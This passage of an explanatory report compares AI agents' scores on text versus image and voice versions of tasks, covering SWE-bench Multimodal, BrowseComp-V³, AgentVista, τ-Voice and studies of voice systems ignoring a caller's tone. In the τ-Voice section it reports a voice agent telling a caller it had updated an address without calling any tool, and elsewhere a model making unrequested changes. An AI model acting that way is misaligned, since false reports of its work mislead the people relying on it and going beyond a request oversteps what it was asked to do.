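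Xue and colleagues had completed only a quarter of the planned runs for 17 of the tasks, including the last three rows above. More runs would change the exact figures, but the neighbour results will probably stay near chance because they are so consistent across models and positions.

The strongest model in the study, GPT-5.4, took only five tasks, which Xue and colleagues chose because they had large gaps. Its results changed dramatically with the set-up:

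| What GPT-5.4 received | Text | Images | Modality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 67.8% | 59.4% | 8.4 points |
| Examples, with thinking switched on | 70.8% | 98.6% | −27.8 points |
| Examples, thinking and a one-sentence instruction | 100.0% | 99.0% | 1.0 point |
| All of these, plus captions naming the shapes | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 points |

GPT-5.4 probably misunderstood the task when the text version gave it only a list of examples, so the negative gap doesn't show that it sees shapes better than it reads their names. With thinking switched on, its text score on a task about removing repeated shapes fell from 99% to 52%. The score rose to 100% with the instruction, which only told it to learn the task from the examples and answer the final query. The last row doesn't test vision either, because the captions supply everything in the images.

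Thinking doesn't always help. On the same five tasks, it lowered Qwen3.5-35B's image score from 38.2% to 26.6%. With thinking, the instruction and captions combined, the score rose to 97.0%.

### From single questions to agents

Results on single questions are only a rough guide to how agents perform. An agent can often enlarge an image or look at it again, which a model answering one question in these tests can't do. But it may also have to read many images correctly in a row. If it reads each one correctly 98% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it will get through ten images without an error only about 82% of the time.

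Earlier images in the context can also lower accuracy. In another test by Xue and colleagues, GPT-5.4 with thinking switched on scored 94.2% when given a stated rule and a single image. Its score fell to 84.4% when 16 other images without answers came first, while its score on the text version stayed at 100%. An agent that keeps a long history of screenshots might lose accuracy in the same way, although Qwen3.5-35B lost less than 3 points in this test.

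Multiple-choice questions may also hide reading errors, since a model that misreads a word can sometimes recover by looking at the options. VISTA-Bench includes 38 questions without options. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 28 of them (73.7%) correctly from text and 19 (50.0%) from images. The sample is small, but this 23.7-point drop is far larger than the model's overall gap of 1.6 points. This matters for agents because they usually have to produce an answer or command without a list of options.

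The gap between a model's text and image scores on one kind of image may not predict its gap on another. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same content in two standard notations, such as a chess position written as a line of characters and drawn as a board. Among eight models that had taken both SEAM and Hua and colleagues' own test, those that scored well on one tended to score well on the other, but the correlation between their gaps on the two tests was −0.03. These are older models with text scores of only 30% to 64% on SEAM, so weak text performance may have hidden some of the gaps there.

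Many of the models in these studies are small, and even the strongest, such as Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, now have more capable successors. Tests on interactive puzzles are closer to agent work, and suggest the gap can shrink quickly between generations. *VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models four puzzles to solve over many steps, either as images or as drawings made of keyboard characters. GPT-5 did better with text on most of them, often succeeding three to four times as frequently. With text, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on one puzzle, worse on another and not significantly differently on the other two. Every model did better with images on a puzzle about equations made of matchsticks, probably because the keyboard characters distorted the digits.

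*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compares three OpenAI models on placing puzzle pieces by following a person's directions. Replacing the picture of the board with a text description raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 52.9% to 66.0% and GPT-5's from 58.4% to 71.7%, but made no significant difference to GPT-5.5's. Small models can still do much worse with images than with text. In *Lost in the Grid* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking solved 64.7% of mazes from text and 10.7% from images.

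A well-designed agent may even use fewer tokens with images than with text. *VISTA* (2026), which is unrelated to VISTA-Bench, describes a harness for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover. The agent performed about equally well whether it saw each screen as an image or as a grid of text, but it used 30.7 million tokens per game with images and 71.9 million with text.

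## Text and visual versions of agent benchmarks

Most matched tests use single questions or short puzzles, whereas an agent that repairs a program or researches a question online may need dozens of steps. To test agents on long tasks that depend on images, researchers have built visual versions of several text benchmarks, including SWE-bench, BrowseComp and WebArena. Agents generally score lower on them than on the originals. But the visual versions contain new tasks, so they differ from the originals in much more than their use of images.

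### Software repair

Each task in SWE-bench gives an agent the code of an open-source project and an issue, which is a user's bug report or feature request. After the agent edits the code, the grader runs tests that failed before the project's developers fixed the problem and should now pass, along with tests that already passed and should still pass. All 2,294 original tasks come from projects written in Python, and only 5.6% include an image. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human engineers confirmed were solvable.

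The visual version, *SWE-bench Multimodal* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), has 619 tasks from 17 JavaScript projects that produce visual output, such as maps, charts and web page layouts. Nearly half of the pictures in the issues are screenshots of websites, and others show code, error messages or diagrams. Some issues include pictures of both the faulty and the expected result. For 69 tasks, the grader displays the repaired page and compares it with the correct one pixel by pixel. Human reviewers considered the pictures necessary in 83.5% of the tasks whose issues included them.

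In 2024, the best agents completed 12.2% of the 517 tasks in the main test set. The top score on SWE-bench Lite, a popular subset of the original SWE-bench, was 43% at the time.

Part of that difference came from the programming language and the difficulty of the new tasks rather than from images. Agentless, one of the four best open-source systems on SWE-bench, relied on a tool for analysing Python code. It completed none of the 102 development tasks, which were set aside for trying out systems, until Yang and colleagues spent 15 hours writing a JavaScript replacement. Even then, it completed only 3.1% of the main test set with GPT-4o and 6.2% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two of the other leading systems depended so heavily on Python that the researchers left them out. Reviewers also estimated that the new tasks would take developers longer than the original SWE-bench tasks, and the correct fixes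 change more files and lines.

Yang and colleagues also ran the development tasks with the images removed. Scores fell by 2 to 3 points, or about three tasks, for each of four combinations of model and harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-agent harness dropped from 16.0% to 13.0%. Its score halved, from 17.6% to 8.8%, on tasks whose images reviewers had judged necessary. On tasks whose images contained only text, its score stayed at 23.1%.

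The agents did better with images but failed most tasks either way. Removing the images also removed the information in them, so the drop in performance isn't a modality gap.

Scores on both versions have risen enormously since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reports the same model's results on four versions of SWE-bench:

| Version | Main difference from Verified | Claude Opus 5 |
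|---|---|---|
| Verified | None | 96.0% |
| Multilingual | Nine programming languages | 89.5% |
| Pro | Larger changes across several files | 79.2% |
| Multimodal | JavaScript projects, with images | 59.4% |

The visual version, Multimodal, is still much harder, with a score 36.6 points lower than on Verified. The Multimodal score comes from the public development tasks, except one that didn't work in Anthropic's system. That leaves about 100 tasks from five projects, so the standard error could be about 5 points, far too small to explain the difference.

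It is less clear whether images cause the lower score on Multimodal, because Opus 5 also scores lower on the other two versions than on Verified. Its odds of success fall by a factor of 2.8 on the multilingual version and 6.3 on Pro, which makes larger changes. If both reductions applied to a benchmark without images, Opus 5 would be expected to score about 57.5%, slightly below its actual score on Multimodal. This estimate is rough, because the two effects may overlap and Multimodal tasks may not be as difficult as Pro tasks in other respects. But ordinary differences between coding benchmarks are evidently large enough to produce a gap of this size.

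The trend is also hard to interpret because it depends on the measure. The 2024 scores were 43% on the text version and 12.2% on the visual version, compared with 96.0% and 59.4% for Opus 5. The gap has grown from 31 to 37 points, but the visual score has risen from 28% to 62% of the text score. The visual error rate has risen from 1.5 to 10 times the text error rate, mainly because so few errors remain on the text version. These changes are approximate because the 2024 figures come from different systems and sets of tasks.

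The text version now has little room for improvement. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an archived leaderboard, the top three models scored between 96.2% and 97.0% in September.

### Web research and web tasks

Recent agents correctly answer most of the questions in BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find on the open web. R&D World (2026), a trade publication, lists single-agent scores of 84.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5, and a score of 84.4% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5 later reached 93.6% when ten copies worked as a team, 3.1 points higher than the best single agent in Anthropic's tests.

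*BrowseComp-V³* (2026) is a visual successor with 300 questions. Each question begins with one or more images, and the evidence is spread across text and pictures on different web pages. Some questions depend on a single region of an image, while others require combining several regions or comparing several images. Agents can search for text or images, open pages, crop pictures, and run a reverse image search, which finds web pages containing a given picture.

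In the first results, from February 2026, GPT-5.2 answered 36.0% of the questions correctly in OmniSeeker, the harness built for the benchmark. It scored 39.1% in OpenAI's web product, the best result for any model. People with PhD-level expertise, who had up to 30 minutes per question, scored 68.0%.

The difference between 93.6% and 39.1% cannot be attributed to modality alone. GPT-5.2 is an older model than Claude Opus 5, and it worked under tighter limits. OmniSeeker stops after 20 rounds and returns only the top five results of each search, whereas Anthropic's single-agent BrowseComp tests allow up to 10 million tokens per question. Raising the limit on rounds improved the scores of the models tested that way. The benchmark's designers also used leading models to screen out easy questions, which partly accounts for the low scores.

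The harness affected scores on individual subjects more than the average suggests. GPT-5.2 scored 50% on science questions in OmniSeeker and 26% in the web product. On technology questions, it scored 28% in OmniSeeker and 48% in the web product. Each subject had 50 questions, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. Still, someone who saw only one set of results might have misjudged which subjects were difficult for the model.

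The human results are better evidence of a visual weakness, because people answered the same questions. People had most trouble with text searches, while all the models had most trouble combining information from text and images. An analysis of failures in four models also found that the most common mistakes were in locating or recognising visual details. The proprietary models made far fewer of these mistakes than the open ones, and planning over many steps became the main obstacle to further improvement.

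*VisBrowse-Bench* (2026) notes that in two other visual successors to BrowseComp, MM-BrowseComp and MMSearch-Plus, the key evidence is often in videos or special files that an agent's tools cannot reach. Even an agent with perfect vision would fail those questions. *BrowseComp-V³* tries to avoid this problem by requiring that public search tools can find all the evidence.

WebArena also has a visual counterpart, VisualWebArena (2024), whose tasks depend on images. These too are new tasks rather than image versions of the originals. The newer WebArena-Pro, however, puts text and visual tasks on the same websites.

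### AgentVista

Other benchmarks start from visual material and have no text version. *AgentVista* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has 209 tasks built around everyday photographs, screenshots and technical diagrams. In one, the agent has to match a style of flooring across several pictures, check which room it is for, look up the product's specifications and calculate the total cost. The written request leaves out the key information in the pictures, so a simple keyword search isn't enough. Agents can search the web, look for images, open pages and run code, for up to 30 rounds.

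Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the 14 models in the first results, at 27.3% (57 tasks). GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both scored 24.4%. These results describe agents in early 2026. Developers have released several generations of models since then, and Gemini 3 Pro is no longer available.

An agent could score this low without having especially poor vision. GPT-5 used tools for nearly 13 rounds per task on average. If each of 13 rounds had a 90% chance of success, and the agent could never recover from a mistake, it would complete about 25% of tasks, close to GPT-5's actual score. The mistakes could be misread photographs, bad searches or wrong calculations.

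The agents were also inconsistent. Gemini 3 Flash completed 21.1% of tasks in one attempt and 51.7% at least once in 16 attempts, although a few of those successes may have been lucky guesses. When it chose the best of its 16 answers, it scored only 30.6%, so it often failed to recognise a correct answer.

Su and colleagues then took tools away from two of the models:

| Tools available | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
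|---|---|---|
| All | 27.3% | 17.7% |
| Search, but no image processing | 26.3% | 13.4% |
| Image processing, but no search | 20.1% | 17.2% |
| None | 18.2% | 13.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro lost 15 tasks without search and only 2 without image processing, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 1 without search and 9 without image processing. Su and colleagues infer that Gemini 3 Pro could extract reliable clues from the original pictures, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 relied more on cropping and enlarging them. The two models' scores may therefore have been low for different reasons, though the numbers of tasks are small.

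Gemini 3 Pro did better on tasks with several images, completing 36.8% of them compared with 23.7% of those with one image. Su and colleagues think that additional views supply details missing from a single picture. They conclude that the main difficulty is using tools over many steps while keeping track of the request's constraints.

Their analysis of individual failures is more direct evidence of a visual weakness than the overall score. Misidentifying something in an image was the most common error in all four models they examined, followed by stating false facts. Agents often enlarged the right part of a picture but still misread it when it was blurry or the clue was subtle. The error labels call for some caution because Gemini 3 Flash assigned them, and it had completed only about a fifth of the tasks itself.

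### The Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark

Google DeepMind's Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark is closer to office work. Agents receive files such as architectural drawings, engineering schematics and clinical scans, and must produce slide decks, spreadsheets, reports or marked-up images. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), published with the launch in November, describes 200 tasks from ten industries that all require the visual files. The tasks are private, which helps keep them out of training data but makes them harder for outsiders to check.

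Each task has about 70 grading criteria, and each criterion has a weight. "Regression" criteria are basic checks that models should pass. "Climb" criteria are harder and should separate the strongest models from the rest. The main score uses only the Climb criteria:

score = total weight of the Climb criteria met / total weight of all Climb criteria

Suppose a task asks for a list of the fire doors on a floor plan and has three Climb criteria. The list must include every door (weight 5), give the correct widths (weight 3) and point out a door that opens the wrong way (weight 2). An agent that gets only the widths wrong scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 70%. Passing a Regression criterion, such as delivering a spreadsheet that opens, does not add to this score.

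Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 57%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 54% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 53%. These scores include partial credit, so an agent could score 57% without producing any flawless deliverables. It would probably score higher if the basic checks counted. Partial-credit scores can be much higher than rates of complete success. In OmniSeeker, GPT-5.2 achieved 57.7% of the intermediate goals in *BrowseComp-V³* but answered only 36.0% of the questions correctly.

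Artificial Analysis runs the agents in its own harness, Stirrup, with tools for viewing images, running code and using the web. Agents can take up to 250 rounds, compared with 30 in AgentVista. Another agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, grades the finished files. GPT-6 Luna is also one of the models tested, so it grades its own work too.

The scores depend on more than how well a model reads drawings. Word documents and text files are the hardest kinds of output, followed by marked-up images, and no model scores above 52% on tasks that require a Word document or a text file. Writing and organising the result could be part of the difficulty, though those tasks may also have harder source material. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in five of the ten industries, including engineering and finance, while Gemini models lead in science and healthcare.

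High scores can also be expensive. Claude Fable 5.2 costs an average of $31.97 per task, while GPT-6.1 Sol scores within ten points of it for $1.11.

### Low scores on text benchmarks

Agents also score low on some recent text benchmarks, which makes their low scores on visual benchmarks weaker evidence of a visual weakness. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.4% on SWE-bench Multimodal but did worse on two other coding benchmarks: 53.4% on FrontierCode, whose tasks come from real changes to open-source projects, and 44.4% on FrontierBench, a set of difficult science and engineering tasks that agents carry out through a command line. In Anthropic's tests, the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 scored 18.7% on FrontierBench, lower than Gemini 3 Pro's score on AgentVista.

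Scores can also be higher on visual benchmarks. R&D World lists GPT-5.5 at 78.7% on the screenshot-based OSWorld-Verified and 58.6% on the text-based SWE-bench Pro. These two scores alone don't show that GPT-5.5 is better with images than with text.

The age of a benchmark explains some of these differences. Designers usually make a new benchmark difficult for current models, and scores rise as models improve. SWE-bench appeared a year before its multimodal version, and BrowseComp appeared about ten months before BrowseComp-V³. The newer benchmark in each pair would probably have lower scores for a while even if images added no difficulty.

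Grading rules can also lower a score. On FrontierCode, Claude Opus 5 did worse with more reasoning effort because it made unrequested improvements, which the grader penalised. A brief instruction to stay within the task recovered most of the loss. The pixel-by-pixel checks in SWE-bench Multimodal could be similarly strict, since a repair that looks right to a person might differ slightly from the reference image.

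## Agents that listen and speak

Researchers can test voice agents on the same tasks as text agents by having a simulated customer say the request aloud. The tools are the same, and the grading is largely the same. In the first such comparison on whole phone calls, the voice agents of early 2026 completed less than half as many tasks under realistic conditions as the best text agent. Newer voice agents have closed most of that gap, which seems to have come at least as much from the underlying models as from the use of audio.

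### How voice agents are built

The older design is a chain of three programs, often called a cascade. A speech-recognition program transcribes the caller, a text model reads the transcript, calls tools and writes a reply, and a speech-synthesis program reads the reply aloud. Developers can use the strongest available text model. The transcript also makes it easier to find out which part failed, as Laskar, Fu and colleagues point out in *From Text to Voice* (2026). But any transcription errors reach the text model, which can't start until the transcript arrives.

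In the other design, a single model takes in sound and produces speech, with no transcript in between. Its mistakes differ from the chain's. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) compares small models of both kinds on noisy recordings. The chain sometimes garbled the most important words, while the direct model often recovered the meaning. In another example, the direct model identified the kind of request but changed "rap" to "rock", while the chain got the word right.

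If an agent mishears "please", the task is unaffected, but a single wrong digit in an order number can make the whole request fail. Chiba, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Talk2Agent* that the usual measures of speech recognition don't directly capture this difference, and they propose measuring how much of the information needed for the task survives.

Voice agents also differ in how they take turns. Many wait for the user to finish before they respond, so they have to guess when the user is done. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that earlier systems left this guess to a very small model. Guessing too soon cut the user off, and guessing too late made the reply feel sluggish. In a full-duplex system, the agent keeps listening while it talks, and has to decide whether a sound from the user is an interruption or just an "mm-hmm".

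Some newer products combine the two designs. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes a full-duplex model that handles the conversation and can pass difficult reasoning and tool calls to a text model such as GPT-6 Astra. The conversation continues while the text model works.

### τ-Voice

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested full-duplex agents on 278 customer-service tasks from an existing text benchmark, τ²-bench. The set has 114 retail tasks (such as exchanging an item), 50 airline tasks (such as changing a flight) and 114 telecom tasks. The grader compares the company's database at the end of the call with the correct result, and a language model checks what the agent told the caller.

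GPT-4.1 writes the simulated caller's lines, including "um" and "uh", and a speech synthesiser reads them aloud. The caller and the agent exchange sound in 200-millisecond slices, so either can talk over the other. In one call about a jigsaw puzzle, the agent stops mid-sentence to answer "Sure, take your time" when the caller says "Give me a moment" to someone else in the room.

Each agent worked under two conditions. In the clean condition, callers had American accents and never interrupted, and there was no background noise, although the sound was still of telephone quality. The realistic condition added other accents, traffic and chatter, dropouts, coughs, interruptions and remarks to other people. All three voice agents used models that handle sound directly. In the table, the first voice score is for clean conditions and the second for realistic ones:

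| Tasks | GPT-5, text | GPT-4.1, text | OpenAI voice | Google voice | xAI voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 81% | 76% | 71% / 45% | 45% / 30% | 48% / 39% |
| Airline | 83% | 53% | 48% / 40% | 28% / 30% | 46% / 36% |
| Telecom | 90% | 34% | 28% / 21% | 20% / 18% | 58% / 40% |
| All | 85% | 54% | 49% / 35% | 31% / 26% | 51% / 38% |

Under realistic conditions, the voice agents' scores were 30% to 45% of GPT-5's text score. The size of the gap depends heavily on which text model they are compared with. In clean conditions, the best voice agent came within 3 points of GPT-4.1, which, unlike GPT-5, doesn't reason before it answers.

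To find out which part of the realistic condition did the damage, Ray and colleagues added one factor at a time to the clean retail calls:

| Retail calls | OpenAI | Google | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71% | 45% | 48% | 55% |
| With noise | 67% | 40% | 46% | 51% |
| With varied accents | 60% | 44% | 30% | 44% |
| With interruptions and other turn-taking | 57% | 33% | 52% | 47% |
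| Everything together | 45% | 30% | 39% | 38% |

Accents lowered scores the most on average, but almost all of the drop came from two of the three models. The smaller differences may be chance, since a score near 50% on 114 tasks has a standard error of almost 5 points. Chance probably also affects the xAI column, where accents alone lowered the score twice as much as accents combined with everything else. The accents came from a speech synthesiser, so results for real speakers could differ.

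None of the three models handled the conversation itself well. OpenAI's model always responded when it should have, but it ignored only 6% of the coughs, murmurs and asides that called for no response. xAI's model ignored 57% of them but interrupted callers 84 times per 100 turns.

Two reviewers then went through 91 failed calls and labelled the first serious error in each. The calls came from two groups of tasks. The first group contained tasks that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 had both completed in text but most voice agents failed in clean conditions. The second contained tasks that most voice agents completed in clean conditions but failed in realistic ones.

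| First serious error | Completed in text, failed in clean calls | Completed in clean calls, failed in realistic ones |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reasoned wrongly | 13 | 16 |
| Agent misheard | 10 | 16 |
| Agent made something up | 6 | 6 |
| Agent went silent or ran out of time | 5 | 5 |
| Simulated caller made a mistake | 9 | 5 |

Mishearing caused the most harm at the start of a call. Agents often got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out letter by letter, and they couldn't do anything else until they had confirmed who was calling. But in clean conditions, reasoning errors were more common, on tasks that two text models had completed. One agent told a caller "I've updated your shipping address" without calling any tool. The reviewers looked at only two groups of failed calls, so the proportions may not hold for failed calls in general.

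### Scores since March 2026

Ray and Dhandhania work at Sierra, which builds customer-service agents and maintains the benchmark. According to Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, the best voice score rose from 30% for OpenAI's model of August 2025 to 67% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026. The last 29 points came in about two months, and Sierra attributes them to the xAI model's ability to reason. The 67% score is about 79% of the text score.

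Artificial Analysis has rerun the benchmark independently. Its results are close to Sierra's for older models but much lower for newer ones:

| Voice system | Sierra | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Realtime (August 2025) | 30% | 30.4% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 35% | 38.8% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 67% | 52.1% |
| GPT-Live-1 | 84.7% | 74.5% |

Artificial Analysis (2026) published the 52.1% figure in June, and the cause of the 15-point difference is unclear. A general difference in method would probably have affected the older models too. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites the 84.7% figure, which is a score for English tasks on Sierra's leaderboard at the end of October. The 74.5% figure is for GPT-Live-1 paired with GPT-6 Astra and comes from a single trial.

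In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* ranked Phonic 1 first with 79.9%, ahead of GPT-Live-1 and Grok Voice 3.0, at 71.6%. The set-ups differed. According to a note in the Chinese edition, *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, GPT-Live-1 received extra instructions to leave reasoning and tools to its text model, and spoke to a caller that ran in real time.

The voice score of 84.7% is almost the same as the text score of 85%, but this doesn't mean that voice agents have caught up, because Sierra's text score comes from models that are about a year old (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5). Giving GPT-6 Astra the same tasks in writing would be a fairer test.

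Voice agents also need some skills that these tasks barely test. One is resuming a report after an interruption, which a written report doesn't require because it stays on the screen. In one study, He and colleagues interrupted five agents as they read out a five-item report. After answering a question, OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 never went back to the report, and its callers missed 80% of the items. With GPT-Live-1, callers missed 7%. But when callers withdrew one of several requests, GPT-Live-1 followed the change only 40% of the time.

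Many voice agents still fail on harder calls. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 144 scenarios, including banking, healthcare and guiding a pedestrian through a city. Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 did best, completing 49% of single attempts. The test has no text version for comparison.

### Spoken reasoning questions

The gap can be even larger in tests on single questions, which have no interruptions or long conversations. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (VERA; Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapted 2,931 questions from five text benchmarks. Language models filtered out questions that depend on diagrams and rewrote the rest for speech, for example by replacing "≥" with "greater than or equal to". A speech synthesiser then read them aloud.

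Voice systems scored 40.4 points lower than text models on average. The gap depended heavily on the type of question:

| Questions | GPT-5, text | GPT-realtime, voice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 48.3% | 27.4% | 20.9 points |
| Competition mathematics | 74.8% | 6.1% | 68.7 points |

These aren't matched comparisons, because GPT-5 and GPT-realtime are different models. Lin and colleagues chose text models built for accuracy because a voice model given text is still designed to respond quickly. VERA is therefore a good measure of what a user gave up in 2025 by speaking instead of typing, but, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, it can't isolate the effect of sound.

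Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning*, tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Phi-4-Multimodal, in both text and speech. They used 1,000 questions of four types, each question with two possible answers. In "web of lies" questions, the model has to follow a chain of claims. For example, Alexis is truthful, Shenna vouches for Alexis, Yolanda vouches for Shenna, and so on. The model then has to decide whether the last person is truthful.

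With an ordinary prompt, this one type accounted for most of the gap. Both models answered about 90% of web of lies questions correctly from text and were close to guessing with speech. Hsu and colleagues think that the models compress speech so much that they lose track of who said what. Mishearing the names doesn't seem to be the main problem, since replacing every name in the text version with a random string lowered Qwen's score by only 3.6 points. (That test covers names that a model mishears the same way each time, but not names that it hears differently from one mention to the next.)

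The other three types may have had small gaps only because the models were bad at them in both forms. Most of the text scores were between 52% and 62%, when guessing would give 50%. Hsu and colleagues also tried instructions tailored to each type. For web of lies, the model had to list the people, write down each claim and then reason step by step. The text scores on the other types rose to between 64% and 83%, and new gaps appeared:

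| Modality gap in points | Qwen, ordinary prompt | Qwen, tailored instructions | Phi-4, ordinary prompt | Phi-4, tailored instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of adjectives | −1.2 | 20.8 | 5.2 | 22.4 |
| Following directions | −5.2 | 0.4 | −1.2 | 15.6 |
| Plausible sports claims | 0.8 | 16.0 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Web of lies | 34.0 | 26.4 | 40.8 | 12.0 |
| All four | 7.1 | 15.9 | 13.1 | 14.9 |

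The instructions raised Phi-4's score on the web of lies task from 50.8% to 75.2% when the questions were spoken, so it could solve many of the questions it had been getting wrong. Its earlier answers suggest that it got them wrong because it nearly always replied to speech with just an answer, whereas it wrote out its reasoning when given text.

Larger voice models no longer have this trouble. Artificial Analysis tests models on Big Bench Audio, a set of 1,000 spoken questions of four types, one of which is web of lies. The best model in June scored 97.1% overall. If the four types are equally common, it answered at least 88% of the web of lies questions correctly.

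### Sound, model and response time

Moving a task from text to voice usually changes three things at once. The request arrives as sound, a different and often weaker model handles it, and that model has to start talking almost immediately. The τ-Voice scores allow a rough separation for OpenAI's models, with GPT-4.1 as a halfway point because it works in text but doesn't reason at length first:

| Points lost at each step | Retail | Airline | Telecom | All |
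|---|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-5 to GPT-4.1, both in text | 5 | 30 | 56 | 31 |
| From GPT-4.1 in text to the voice model in clean calls | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| From clean to realistic calls | 26 | 8 | 7 | 14 |

Most of the overall loss happens before any sound is involved, but in retail, which requires many names, addresses and order numbers, realistic conditions cause most of the loss. The middle step is the least certain because GPT-4.1 isn't the text version of the voice model. Google's voice model scored 23 points below GPT-4.1 in clean calls, probably in part because it is a weaker model.

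Laskar and colleagues better isolated the effect of speech by converting two text benchmarks for tool calling into speech and comparing scores on the same items. On one of them, Confetti, Qwen3-Omni had the smallest drop from text to speech, at 1.8 points. GPT-Realtime-1.5, which is also the OpenAI voice model in τ-Voice, had the largest, at 4.8 points. When the models made errors, they usually chose the right kind of tool call but filled in a wrong value, such as a misheard name. The items test one request at a time, so they don't include the repeated chances for error in a long call.

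The first step in the table combines a weaker model with less time to think, and these are related because developers of voice agents have often chosen fast models to spare callers a long silence. In VERA, systems that began to respond within 1.5 seconds all scored about 10%, regardless of their design. Extra thinking time hardly helped the voice models of 2025. Lin and colleagues also built a chain in which GPT-5 reasoned and a faster model narrated the result. It did better than the other voice systems but fell well short of GPT-5 in text, partly because the narration introduced errors.

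The newest voice models benefit much more from reasoning. Artificial Analysis has tested several at different settings, which keeps the sound the same:

| Voice model and settings | τ-Voice | Big Bench Audio | Seconds to first sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal to high | 30.8% to 39.8% | 71.8% to 96.6% | 1.12 to 1.14 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1, minimal to high | 38.0% to 45.7% | 86.8% to 95.8% | 0.97 to 1.21 |
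| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal to high | 26.2% to 37.7% | 71.3% to 96.6% | 0.96 to 2.99 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live, standard to extended thinking | 30.1% to 68.6% | 91.7% to 97.7% | 1.18 to 1.35 |

More reasoning added 8 to 12 points on τ-Voice for three of the models and 38 for the fourth, though Google may have changed more than the thinking time in the fourth model. The delay before the model starts speaking grew very little in three of the four cases, but a model can say "Let me check that" before it has an answer. Some models now respond quickly and also score high on easy reasoning questions. Phonic 1 scored 98.9% on Big Bench Audio and took 0.61 seconds to start speaking. VERA's competition mathematics is much harder, so faster models may still be less accurate there.

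The text model also affects performance when the voice model stays the same. GPT-Live-1 scored 59.3% on τ-Voice when paired with Sol at low effort and 74.5% with Astra at medium effort, although each score comes from one trial.

Whether an agent uses a chain or a direct model may matter less. Ray and colleagues tested no chains, though Sierra considers that comparison the cleanest way to separate the effect of voice from the effect of the model's design. Some evidence comes from Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, where people call agents with simpler tasks, such as booking a dental appointment. A chain from the voice company ElevenLabs succeeded 90.5% of the time, almost the same as GPT-Realtime-2 at 89.8%. On Artificial Analysis' main leaderboard, success rates for direct models range from 29.1% to 94.8%.

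### When the voice carries the meaning

Models do worse with text than with audio on some tasks. Hsu and colleagues also ran their two models on MMSU, a benchmark whose questions often depend on how something sounds. Qwen scored 80.1% with recordings and 49.0% with text, while Phi-4 scored 71.9% with recordings and 47.5% with text. A chain that reduces speech to a plain transcript would also lose the information about how it sounds.

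A direct model can still fail to use what it hears. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, put four commercial voice systems in situations where the caller's words and tone pointed to opposite decisions:

- An emergency dispatcher calls back after a dropped call. The caller is crying but insists that nothing is wrong.
- A bank officer confirms a transfer of $8,400. The caller authorises it in a frightened voice.
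- A recruiter signs up volunteers for a food drive. The caller agrees with obvious sarcasm.

For comparison, callers also spoke in a calm or sincere voice. Each system handled each version five times. Tone changed the decision in one of the 120 calls. All four systems closed every call from the crying caller as routine and signed up every sarcastic volunteer. They approved the frightened caller's transfer in 19 of 20 calls.

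When asked about the emotion, GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus reliably reported distress, fear or sarcasm in the recordings, and did so less often for the calm or sincere versions. A text model given only the words almost never reported distress or fear, so the three systems must have been using the sound. The fourth system, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, often couldn't distinguish the versions.

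Answering "Does the speaker sound frightened?" is easier than noticing fear without being asked, so Bartelds and colleagues also told the systems to pay attention to how callers sounded. This made little useful difference. GPT Realtime 2 flagged more transfers, but it flagged calm callers as often as frightened ones, in three of five calls each. In the bank calls, a stronger instruction worked better. It told the systems not to act on words alone if the voice suggested distress or coercion. Gemini then flagged all five frightened callers, GPT Realtime 2 and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus flagged four each, and every system still approved four of the five calm transfers.

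The same instruction barely helped the dispatcher. The systems mentioned the caller's distress more often but still ended 19 of the 20 calls. The sample was small and all the speech was synthetic, although five human listeners recognised the intended emotion every time. The researchers also decided which responses were right, but a real recruiter might well sign up a sarcastic volunteer.

Even when asked directly about the speaker, the systems sometimes answered based on the words instead of the sound of the voice. When older-sounding voices read lines written for a young child, GPT Realtime 2 estimated a child's age in all 40 attempts. When speakers with five different accents read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands, most systems usually named the country in the passage. GPT Realtime 2 described features of an Italian accent in an Australian's voice.

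## Agents that use video

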